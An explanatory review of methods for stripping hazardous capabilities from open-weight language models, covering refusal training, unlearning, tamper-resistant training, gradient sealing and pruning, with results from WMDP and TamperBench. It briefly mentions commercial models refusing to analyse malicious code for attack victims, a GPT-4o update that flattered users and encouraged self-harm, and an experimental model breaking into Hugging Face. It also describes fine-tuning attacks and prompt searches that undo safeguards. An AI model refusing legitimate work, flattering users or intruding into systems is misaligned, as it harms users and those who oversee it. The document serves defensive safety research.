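# Removing Capabilities from AI Models by Structure or by Fine-Tuning Before Releasing Their Weights

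## What a restricted model variant is and what releasing weights changes

A restricted variant of an AI model is a version meant to lack one or more hazardous capabilities that another version has or would have had. Most of these capabilities are dual-use. Knowledge of virology helps researchers make vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen, and people can use the same skill to find software flaws whether they want to patch them or exploit them. A developer with only one version has to give such a capability to everyone or to no one. The problem is hardest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer has no control over a copy on someone else's computer.

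Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a developer that wants one version of its model that can discuss advanced virology, for a vetted biosecurity laboratory, and a public version that cannot but is otherwise equally capable. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) similarly suggested giving everyday users a model without the hazardous knowledge and approved users, including virology researchers, the unrestricted one. In their scheme, the developer runs both versions on its own computers. Several of the usual safeguards stop working if the public version is instead a file that people can download.

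### What the file contains

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a small amount of code that combines them. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Releasing the weights means publishing these numbers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a typical release, in which the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file and fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor.

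Like nearly all current language models, gpt-oss-120b is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each of its 36 layers updates the list of numbers that represents each token. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens through 64 parallel units called attention heads. The MLP processes each token separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a value that depends on that sum. The MLPs contain about 98% of gpt-oss-120b's parameters.

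A mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP into many sub-networks, the experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b the router picks 4 of 128, so only about 5.1 billion parameters are active for any one token. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write the computation this way. For a token with internal state $x$, the router computes one score per expert, $r(x) = W_r x$, and the layer's output is

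$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $g_i(x)$ is the weight it receives, and the sum runs over the $K$ experts with the highest scores. Each expert has its own row in the matrix $W_r$. A developer can therefore delete an expert together with its row, and the rest of the network still runs. Whether the deletion removes anything in particular is another matter. Despite the name, ordinary training does not produce a virology expert, and Jin and colleagues start from the premise that hazardous and general knowledge are mixed across all the experts.

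The weights get their values in stages. Pretraining starts from random numbers and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of general text, each time in the direction that would have improved the model's prediction (the gradient). Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can use it too. A form that needs less compute, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to the large ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that many adapters can share one base model, so a developer could in principle train the virology knowledge into an adapter and withhold it. They caution that adapters may be too small to hold what a model learns in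 pretraining.

### From behaviour to structure to data

A developer can intervene at four points, which lie roughly on a line from the model's behaviour, through its structure, to its training data.

- Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests. Some values in the file change, but the knowledge needed to answer stays in it.
- Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. The file keeps every part it had, with different values. The usual baseline is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which scrambles the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, on hazardous text.
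- Structural removal deletes identifiable parts, such as neurons, attention heads, experts or added modules, and the released file no longer contains them.
- Data filtering leaves hazardous text out of the training data. The file has the same shape as an ordinary model's, with values that the missing text never influenced.

In practice, developers combine these methods. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and later trained the models to refuse. REX, a method from Jin and colleagues, moves hazardous knowledge into added experts, deletes those experts, and then applies a light round of RMU to the remaining weights because some of the knowledge remains in them. A good result from such a combination does not by itself show which method was responsible.

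In the opening case, filtering requires separate training runs for the laboratory's model and the public's model. Anthropic considers this prohibitively expensive at the frontier. Methods such as GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) are meant to avoid that expense. GRAM builds removable modules into a model during a single pretraining run.

### Why a download needs different safeguards

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can put other software between the model and its users. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a less capable model. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers,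 and Anthropic planned a similar programme that would lift the biology and chemistry classifiers for selected researchers. Anthropic could therefore restrict Fable 5 without removing knowledge of subjects such as virology from its weights.

Gating moves the control inside the model by letting the developer switch a part on or off when the model runs. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a small virology module with a gate that opens when a request calls for that knowledge. When the gate opens, the system checks the user's credentials and stops the answer if they are missing. The paper reports no experiments on this design.

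Neither safeguard survives a download. Filters outside the model are trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note; the downloader can simply not run them. Gates fail for a slightly less obvious reason. Roland and colleagues write the output of a layer with removable modules as

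$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_i$ is a module and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Setting $m_i$ to 0 is gating. Leaving the weights of $E_i$ out of the file is deletion. The two give identical outputs on every prompt, so no amount of questioning the model will tell them apart. But a person who holds the gated file can set $m_i$ back to 1, and a person who holds the other file has nothing to switch on.

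In an open-weight release, only deleted or never-learned parameters can count as absent. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which builds on REX, describes a public model that contains no parameters from the removable experts, while the developer keeps the full version for authorized users. That full version is worth stealing because it contains the missing experts. Deletion guarantees that certain parameters are gone, but a capability could still depend partly on the parameters that remain. Refusal training and unlearning do not guarantee the removal of any parameters, because every parameter that carried the knowledge is still in the file in altered form.

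The other difference is that a developer cannot undo a release. Casper and colleagues compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over 3 million times a month when they wrote. When OpenAI released that model, it acknowledged that attackers could fine-tune it and that the company would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. Developers also cannot see what people do with their copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the loss of monitoring and the inability to rescind access among five properties that set downloadable models apart.

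How much this matters depends on how capable downloadable models are. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about their comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's models.

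Open models also do useful work that restricted ones refuse. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The platform used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because the commercial American models it tried first would not analyse some of the malicious code. Hall uses the incident in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* to illustrate the limits of developer control. It also shows that a clumsy restriction can keep the victims of an attack from using a model to investigate it.

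### How researchers measure removal

A removal experiment needs two datasets, a forget set on which the model's performance should fall and a retain set on which it should stay the same. Li and colleagues, for instance, built their biology forget set from research papers and used general encyclopedia text as their retain set.

The common test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark those researchers published. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while the public dataset has 3,668 according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, and left out sensitive material so that the test could not serve as a manual. Guessing scores 25%,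 so a variant with that score does no better on the test than one that knows nothing. A score of 44% means that a good part of the knowledge is still accessible.

The usual test of a model's other capabilities is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, on which gpt-oss-120b scores 90.0%. The ideal variant scores 25% on WMDP and the same as the original model on MMLU. MMLU includes subjects closely related to the target, such as college biology and virology, and the average can stay unchanged despite a large drop in one of them. Multiple-choice tests also have other limits, which matter most when checking whether useful knowledge survives.

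Both scores describe the model as released. People who download it may train it further, so researchers also measure recovery, the return of a removed capability after further training, against a model that never lost it. Jin and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that originally scored 83.2% on the biology part of WMDP. RMU lowered the score to 44.1%, but 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, the kind a developer would do anyway rather than an attack, raised it to 78.3%, recovering 34 of the 39 points lost. The REX variant rose from 32.4% to 42.8% over the same training, recovering about 10 of 51 points. The experiment comes from the inventors of REX, but it still shows that a model's score at release can be a poor guide to its score after further training.

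Recovery figures also depend heavily on how much training the experimenters allow. Roland and colleagues test their variants with about half a million tokens, one five-hundredth of the amount in the Qwen3.5 experiment, though all of them come from the removed subject. They say this represents a limited adversary, and they expect partial recovery with more data, even from a model that never saw the filtered text. Casper and colleagues make the stronger claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A developer can at best hope for tamper resistance, meaning that undoing the safeguard takes a lot of data, computing and skill.

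### What is in dispute

Researchers and developers broadly agree on the account so far. They disagree on four questions.

- Is the capability gone, or only hidden? Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of their unlearned models, recovered almost nothing, and took this as a sign of real removal. The rebound of RMU on Qwen3.5 suggests that much of the knowledge was there all along.
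- What does recovery cost, and whom does that cost stop? OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk threshold in biology and cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to build in enough resistance to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards as a key gap in the evidence.
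- Can hazardous capabilities be separated from useful ones? Anthropic, which helped to develop GRAM, allows that some may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method will part them cleanly.
- What follows for releasing weights? *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the danger that risks spread irreversibly after a release, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss-120b rested partly on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other sources already allow: on most of its biology tests, some existing open model came close to the deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. That argument is not available to a developer whose model would be the first open one with the capability, and such a developer has to rely much more on the removal itself.

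## The case for training a finished model to refuse or to forget

Much of the appeal of refusal training and unlearning is that both start from an existing model. A developer may discover a hazardous capability only after pretraining, when starting again is often prohibitively expensive, as Xiao, Xu and colleagues point out in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). That developer can still fine-tune the model, and so can a company that adapts someone else's open model and had no say in its pretraining data.

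Fine-tuning also takes much less compute than pretraining. Li and colleagues made a model unlearn a subject by updating only three of its layers, which let them apply the method to a model with 34 billion parameters. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compares twelve unlearning methods, each run for 125 steps on a single server with eight graphics processors. If the result is too strict or too lax, the developer can change the examples and train again from the same starting point. A developer who filters pretraining data may not learn that the filter failed until the end of a long run, as Casper and colleagues note.

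Another advantage of refusal training over any method that removes knowledge is that the model can respond to the purpose of a request. A model that knows virology can explain to a student how vaccines work and decline to help someone make a virus more transmissible. A variant without virology can't help the student. In cybersecurity, legitimate and harmful uses overlap even more, and Li and colleagues warn that unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers. But the model has to rely on what the user says about the purpose, so a user who lies may get the answer. A model can also refuse a legitimate request, as the American models did when they would not analyse malicious code for Hugging Face.

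Training a finished model to forget can also stop it from using hazardous text that a user supplies. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had never learned about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Some unlearning techniques prevented this, presumably because they disrupt how the model processes hazardous text, whether it remembers the text or reads it. However, these techniques did not withstand tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal activations made to weaken a safeguard.

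### Refusal training step by step

Refusal training usually begins with demonstrations. Developers collect hazardous requests, write a suitable refusal for each, and fine-tune the model to predict the refusal. For a request $x$ and a refusal $y$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to $y$ as a response to $x$. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable. The data also need harmless requests with helpful answers, since otherwise the model could learn to refuse everything.

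Preference training usually follows. Each request now comes with two responses and a label that marks the better one. For a hazardous request, the refusal $y^+$ is better than the compliant answer $y^-$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate model to predict such judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses get high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate model and minimizes

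$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model saved before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer, with both measured against the frozen copy.

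The choice between the two kinds of training affects how much else the model loses. Fan and colleagues used both to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, reject questions about biosecurity. DPO left its instruction-following and mathematics roughly unchanged. A method that trains on fixed refusals did much more damage. They attribute this to its stricter loss, which pushes up the probability of one particular response, whereas DPO only requires that one response score higher than another. Running a little DPO first reduced the damage.

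Neither loss requires the model to lose the knowledge. Both depend only on the probabilities of whole responses, and changing the first few words is enough to turn an answer into a refusal. Training on the harmless requests even favors keeping the knowledge, because answering them well requires much of it. Consistent with this, Fan and colleagues found that methods that teach rejection lowered multiple-choice scores less than other kinds of unlearning did, so a model may decline an open question and still pick the right option from a list. Researchers had also shown by 2023 that a handful of fine-tuning steps could remove a model's refusals.

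### Unlearning and the objective of RMU

Unlearning aims at a model that could not give the answer even if it complied. RMU tries to achieve this at one layer partway through the network. Before training, the developer picks a random direction $u$ of length 1 and a scale $c$. Training then minimizes a sum of two terms, which *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives in this form:

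$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2\right].$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the model's activation for token $t$ at the chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the original model's activation for the same token, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The forget term pulls the activation of every token in hazardous text towards the same point, $c\,u$. Later layers then receive almost the same input for each of these tokens, which leaves them little information for producing an answer. The retain term keeps activations on ordinary text close to the original model's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The objective doesn't specify a replacement answer, so an RMU model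 tends to answer hazardous questions with nonsense.

Li and colleagues also describe a version called CUT, which uses a chosen direction instead of a random one. They prompted the original model as a novice and as an expert in a subject, subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones, and pushed the model along the difference. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. None of the three earlier methods they tried brought the biology score below 45%. On the larger Yi-34B, CUT lowered MMLU by about four points.

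Those results date from 2024, and researchers have since proposed many refinements. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes *AdapRMU*, which adjusts the scale $c$ to the size of the activations. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) gets lower WMDP scores than RMU on two small models, with slightly higher MMLU scores. RMU is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), and Fan and colleagues ranked it as having the best overall balance between forgetting and usefulness in their comparison. They asked versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct open questions on biosecurity and used a second model to judge whether each reply contained the right answer. The original model's replies were judged to contain it 70% of the time, and the RMU version's 16%. NPO (negative preference optimization), which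 trains only against the bad response, reduced this to 2%. But the NPO model scored 46% on MMLU, against 60% for RMU, and its sample answer to a biosecurity question just repeated one meaningless string.

Unlike refusal training, however, RMU does not take the purpose of a request into account. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes it as highly sensitive to keywords, since a hazardous concept in the prompt distorts the activations for all later tokens. A vaccine researcher's question can trigger this distortion as easily as an attacker's. CUT likewise caused large drops in performance on introductory virology and computer security. This kind of mechanism may also leave the hazardous knowledge in the model, and relearning tests on unlearned models suggest that it does.

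### Training against simulated tampering

If ordinary fine-tuning can undo a safeguard, a developer can try to train the safeguard to withstand it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker might.
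3. Measure how well the safeguard holds in the copy, and compute the change in weights that would make it hold better.
4. Apply that change to the original model, together with a change that protects its other abilities.
5. Repeat from step 2 with other simulated attacks.

In symbols, the developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimize

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

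where $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $A$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard has survived, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still works normally. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance. An exact solution would have to trace the effect of each weight through every step of the attack. TAR takes a shortcut and applies the change computed for the attacked copy directly to the original.

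The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious option of making the attacker's own loss as high as possible, but the model learned to raise the loss very high in the first few steps of an attack, after which the simulated attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with a loss that rewards uncertainty, so that the model spreads its probability over many possible next words after the attack. The safeguard then eventually held along the whole simulated attack.

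They then tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which TAR's training had not included. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "Other knowledge" is MMLU without the subjects related to the target.

| Target (WMDP) | No safeguard | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | Other knowledge: no safeguard, RMU, TAR |
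|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2, then 64.9 | 28.1, then 35.2 | 67.3, 65.8, 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5, then 46.0 | 28.4, then 27.1 | 68.2, 67.6, 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5, then 42.2 | 23.6, then 28.6 | 68.2, 66.8, 60.7 |

The attacks reversed most of RMU's effect but little of TAR's. TAR lowered scores on other knowledge by an average of 10.6 points, much more than RMU did. Its protection also varied against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones. The refusal version of TAR gave weaker protection. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model.

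In 2024 this looked like the first real progress on a problem that some researchers considered intractable, but outside tests have been less encouraging. Casper and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone even state-of-the-art fine-tuning and unlearning safeguards within dozens of steps. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attack the defences, the best result that Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred steps, even for methods built to resist tampering. Defences that last longer tend to substantially reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

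They suggest that developers might get better results by running such training for longer, starting it during pretraining, or simulating a wider range of attacks. They also concede that training a finished model may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why the changes come undone so easily. A model's activations on the forget set vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the few high-variance directions, and relearning restores exactly these first. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that an attacker has reversed after $T$ steps is about

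$$1 - e^{-k\sigma^2 T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that direction and $k$ is a constant. High-variance directions recover within a few steps, low-variance ones very slowly. Their remedy is to take the high-variance directions out of the unlearning loss, so that training has to work on the others.

The remedy did little when they added it to RMU alone. After relearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.9% on their cybersecurity test, against 54.6% with plain RMU and 57.6% for the original model. Their best combination used a different unlearning loss and an existing technique that filters the weight updates in a similar way. It kept the score after relearning to 31.6% and barely lowered the MMLU score. That trade-off is far better than TAR's, but the evidence comes from the method's inventors and covers one kind of attack, and such evidence has not held up well so far.

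### What TamperBench measured

Part of the difficulty has been that each research team chose the attacks used to test its own defence. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. For each model and attack, *TamperBench* ran an automated search over 40 configurations, as a determined attacker would, and kept the most harmful result.

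They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. They counted a result only if the tampered model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this condition, one attack on the open model Qwen3-8B produced high harmfulness scores while cutting its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, which would leave the model of little help to anyone.

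Each of the 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The few larger models tested were no more resistant. Under the same type of attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart 0.83. Ordinary post-training, which includes refusal training, made the Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with but the Llama 3 models slightly easier.

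TAR was the most effective of the five added defences. It lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The drop is considerably larger than the one in the 2024 paper, which used the easier MMLU.

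Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09 and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

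TamperBench is strong evidence about refusal and weaker evidence about forgetting. Its harmfulness score measures whether a model complies with requests, and Hossain and colleagues say they did not study safeguards that rely on a model lacking knowledge. Most of the models are also small. Still, TamperBench shows about as clearly as any result in this field that refusals can't be expected to last in a model whose weights are public.

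### Sealing the route by which a model learns

TAR practises against an attack. A proposal from September 2026 tries to block the learning itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, ask what determines how fast a low score will rise under further training. They show that a single small step of fine-tuning can raise the forbidden capability by at most about

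$$\eta\, L\, \lVert \Pi g \rVert,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $g$ is the gradient from the attacker's data, $\Pi g$ is the part of that gradient that affects the forbidden capability, and $L$ is a constant. Ordinary unlearning lowers the current score but does nothing in particular to make $\Pi g$ small.

Their method relies on the gates in the MLP neurons of Llama and Qwen models. Each gate computes a weighted sum $u$ of the neuron's inputs $h$ and passes it through a function $\phi$ that is almost flat when $u$ is strongly negative. The gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to $\phi'(u)\,h$, where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$, so fine-tuning hardly changes the gate when the slope is close to zero.

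The developer first fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on text from the forbidden subject and records which gates become more active. The developer then trains the original model with a penalty of $\max(0,\, u - \tau)^2$ on those gates whenever it processes forbidden text. The penalty is zero once $u$ is below a negative threshold $\tau$, so it pushes the gates into the flat region and leaves them there. Other terms in the loss suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal ones.

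The evidence for gradient sealing is mixed, and the effects are more modest than the name suggests. In one preliminary experiment, the researchers blocked all learning through the 10% of MLP channels most involved in learning the forbidden material. The model still learned about three quarters as much as it did without the block, so most of the learning happened elsewhere in the model. Sealing is also partial. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, it reduced the average slope of the selected gates by about 24% on forbidden text and by 11% on text the model should handle normally.

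The main test used facts about invented authors that the models had never seen. The attacker trained the model on facts about these authors that the defender had not used, and the researchers recorded the attacker's highest score while the model kept at least 90% of its usefulness. On the smallest Llama model, sealing lowered this score from 50.1% to 27.9%, and the best rival method lowered it to 30.5%. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, sealing made no real difference (98.5% without a defence and 98.4% with sealing). On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, sealing raised the attacker's score from 53.7% to 86.2%, and most of the rival methods also raised it.

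Li, Wang and colleagues also tried to restore hazardous knowledge that Zephyr-7B had already unlearned. The biology score after the attack was 34.1% with sealing and 34.8% with RMU, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. In earlier tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, however, attacks had brought an RMU model back to 64.9%. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but the short length of the newer attack more likely explains most of the gap between the two RMU results. Because RMU withstood this attack so easily, the test provides little evidence about whether sealing improves on RMU. Encouragingly, the sealed models could still learn a harmless subject, economics, about as well as undefended ones. Developers of open models would need this because people download such models largely to adapt them.

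### How much the safeguard has to withstand

A defender of fine-tuning can accept nearly all of this but argue that the standard is wrong. Enough training can undo any safeguard, so the aim is only to increase the effort an attacker needs to undo it. Tamirisa and colleagues limit the effort a safeguard must withstand by assuming that an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, because at that point the attacker could train a model without safeguards.

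Defences fall far short of that limit. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning is a tiny fraction of a pretraining run and costs little. The reply works better for people who put little effort into undoing the training, or who undo it without trying. Hossain and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a weaker attack that was shorter and used mostly harmless data. When they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B reached a harmfulness score of only 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. The improvement was much smaller on the base version of Llama-3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, no version of either defence tuned this way kept the score below 0.82.

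Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. One of the defences in TamperBench reduced average harmfulness after such training from 0.35 to 0.26, although it did nothing against deliberate attacks. A developer who releases weights could reasonably want that protection for the many users who only mean to adapt the model to their own work.

The other reply is that the safeguard only needs to hold on a hosted model, and the case for fine-tuning is much stronger there. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that only people who have the weights can carry out attacks that change weights or internal activations. Outsiders have to use prompts, or a fine-tuning service if the developer offers one. With such a service, the developer can inspect the training data, change how the training runs, and repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these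 defences are unavailable when other people fine-tune the model on their own computers.

Unlearning adds protection beyond refusals in this setting, because a user who tricks the model into complying may still get nothing useful. Li and colleagues tested this with an automated search for prompts that defeat a safeguard. The search succeeded against the ordinary Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the CUT version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This evidence is thin, because they tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and Fan and colleagues later found that RMU and its relatives were generally more vulnerable to such prompts than methods like NPO. But the developer of a hosted model can also use classifiers, watch for misuse, and train the model again when someone finds a way through.

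Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for hosted models, and they state that CUT does not prevent open models from relearning hazardous information.

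## The case for pruning a finished model

Pruning removes parts of the network that fine-tuning would leave in the released file. If a model's ability to write code or answer virology questions depends mostly on certain neurons, a developer could find those neurons in an existing model, delete them and release the rest. This would require no new pretraining and very little computing. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) ran all the main experiments in *Dissecting Language Models* on one consumer graphics card.

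They also see a safety advantage in deletion. People can often strengthen a skill by reversing the fine-tuning method that removes it, whereas deleting neurons is unlikely to make a model more harmful. They expected deletion to be more likely to eradicate a behaviour than to hide it, but they did not check this by retraining their pruned models because that was too costly for them.

### How selective pruning works

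Their method, selective pruning, starts from a forget set and a retain set. A neuron's activation, or output, is close to zero for most tokens. A neuron with large activations on code is probably contributing something to the model's handling of code. The importance of neuron $n$ for a dataset $D$ is therefore the average size of its activation:

$$I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|,$$

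where $z_n(d)$ is the activation of the neuron on item $d$. The score compares the two datasets:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. With these two formulas, the procedure is short.

1. Run the model on both datasets and record the activations.
2. Compute the score of every neuron.
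3. Delete the neurons with the highest scores by setting all their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time.
4. Go back to step 1 with the pruned model, and stop when general performance has fallen as far as the developer will accept.

The repetition matters because other parts of a network sometimes take over the functions of the deleted ones. The following example uses invented numbers for a developer who wants to remove coding and keep everything else.

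| Neuron | Importance on code | Importance on general text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.1 |

The developer deletes A. Suppose C then becomes more active on code, and its importance there rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Its score is now 10, so the developer deletes it next. B was nearly as active on code as A, but general text depends on B just as much as code does, so B stays in the model, along with whatever it contributes to coding.

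### What the cuts removed and what they cost

Pochinkov and Schoots tested pruning on several families of language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, they lowered the accuracy of next-token predictions on code by about 35%, while accuracy on general text fell by 5%. When they lowered accuracy on code by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. They also measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. When perplexity rose 64-fold on code, it doubled on general text, which is a large loss for a general-purpose model.

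Pruning removed other targets with less damage to the rest of the model. It cut an image classifier's accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on everything else fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. In GPT-2 Large, pruning cut the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3% with little effect on ordinary text. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code as a whole, because the more similar the forget set and the retain set are, the more neurons they share.

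The results also depended on how each model was trained. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP neurons in OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text was 59.6 percentage points. When they pruned neurons in the attention units, it was 28.4. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap was about 46 points either way. OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread skills over more neurons and were surprised to see the opposite. For a developer with a finished model, whether it was trained with dropout is a matter of luck, because that choice was made long before anyone decided what to remove.

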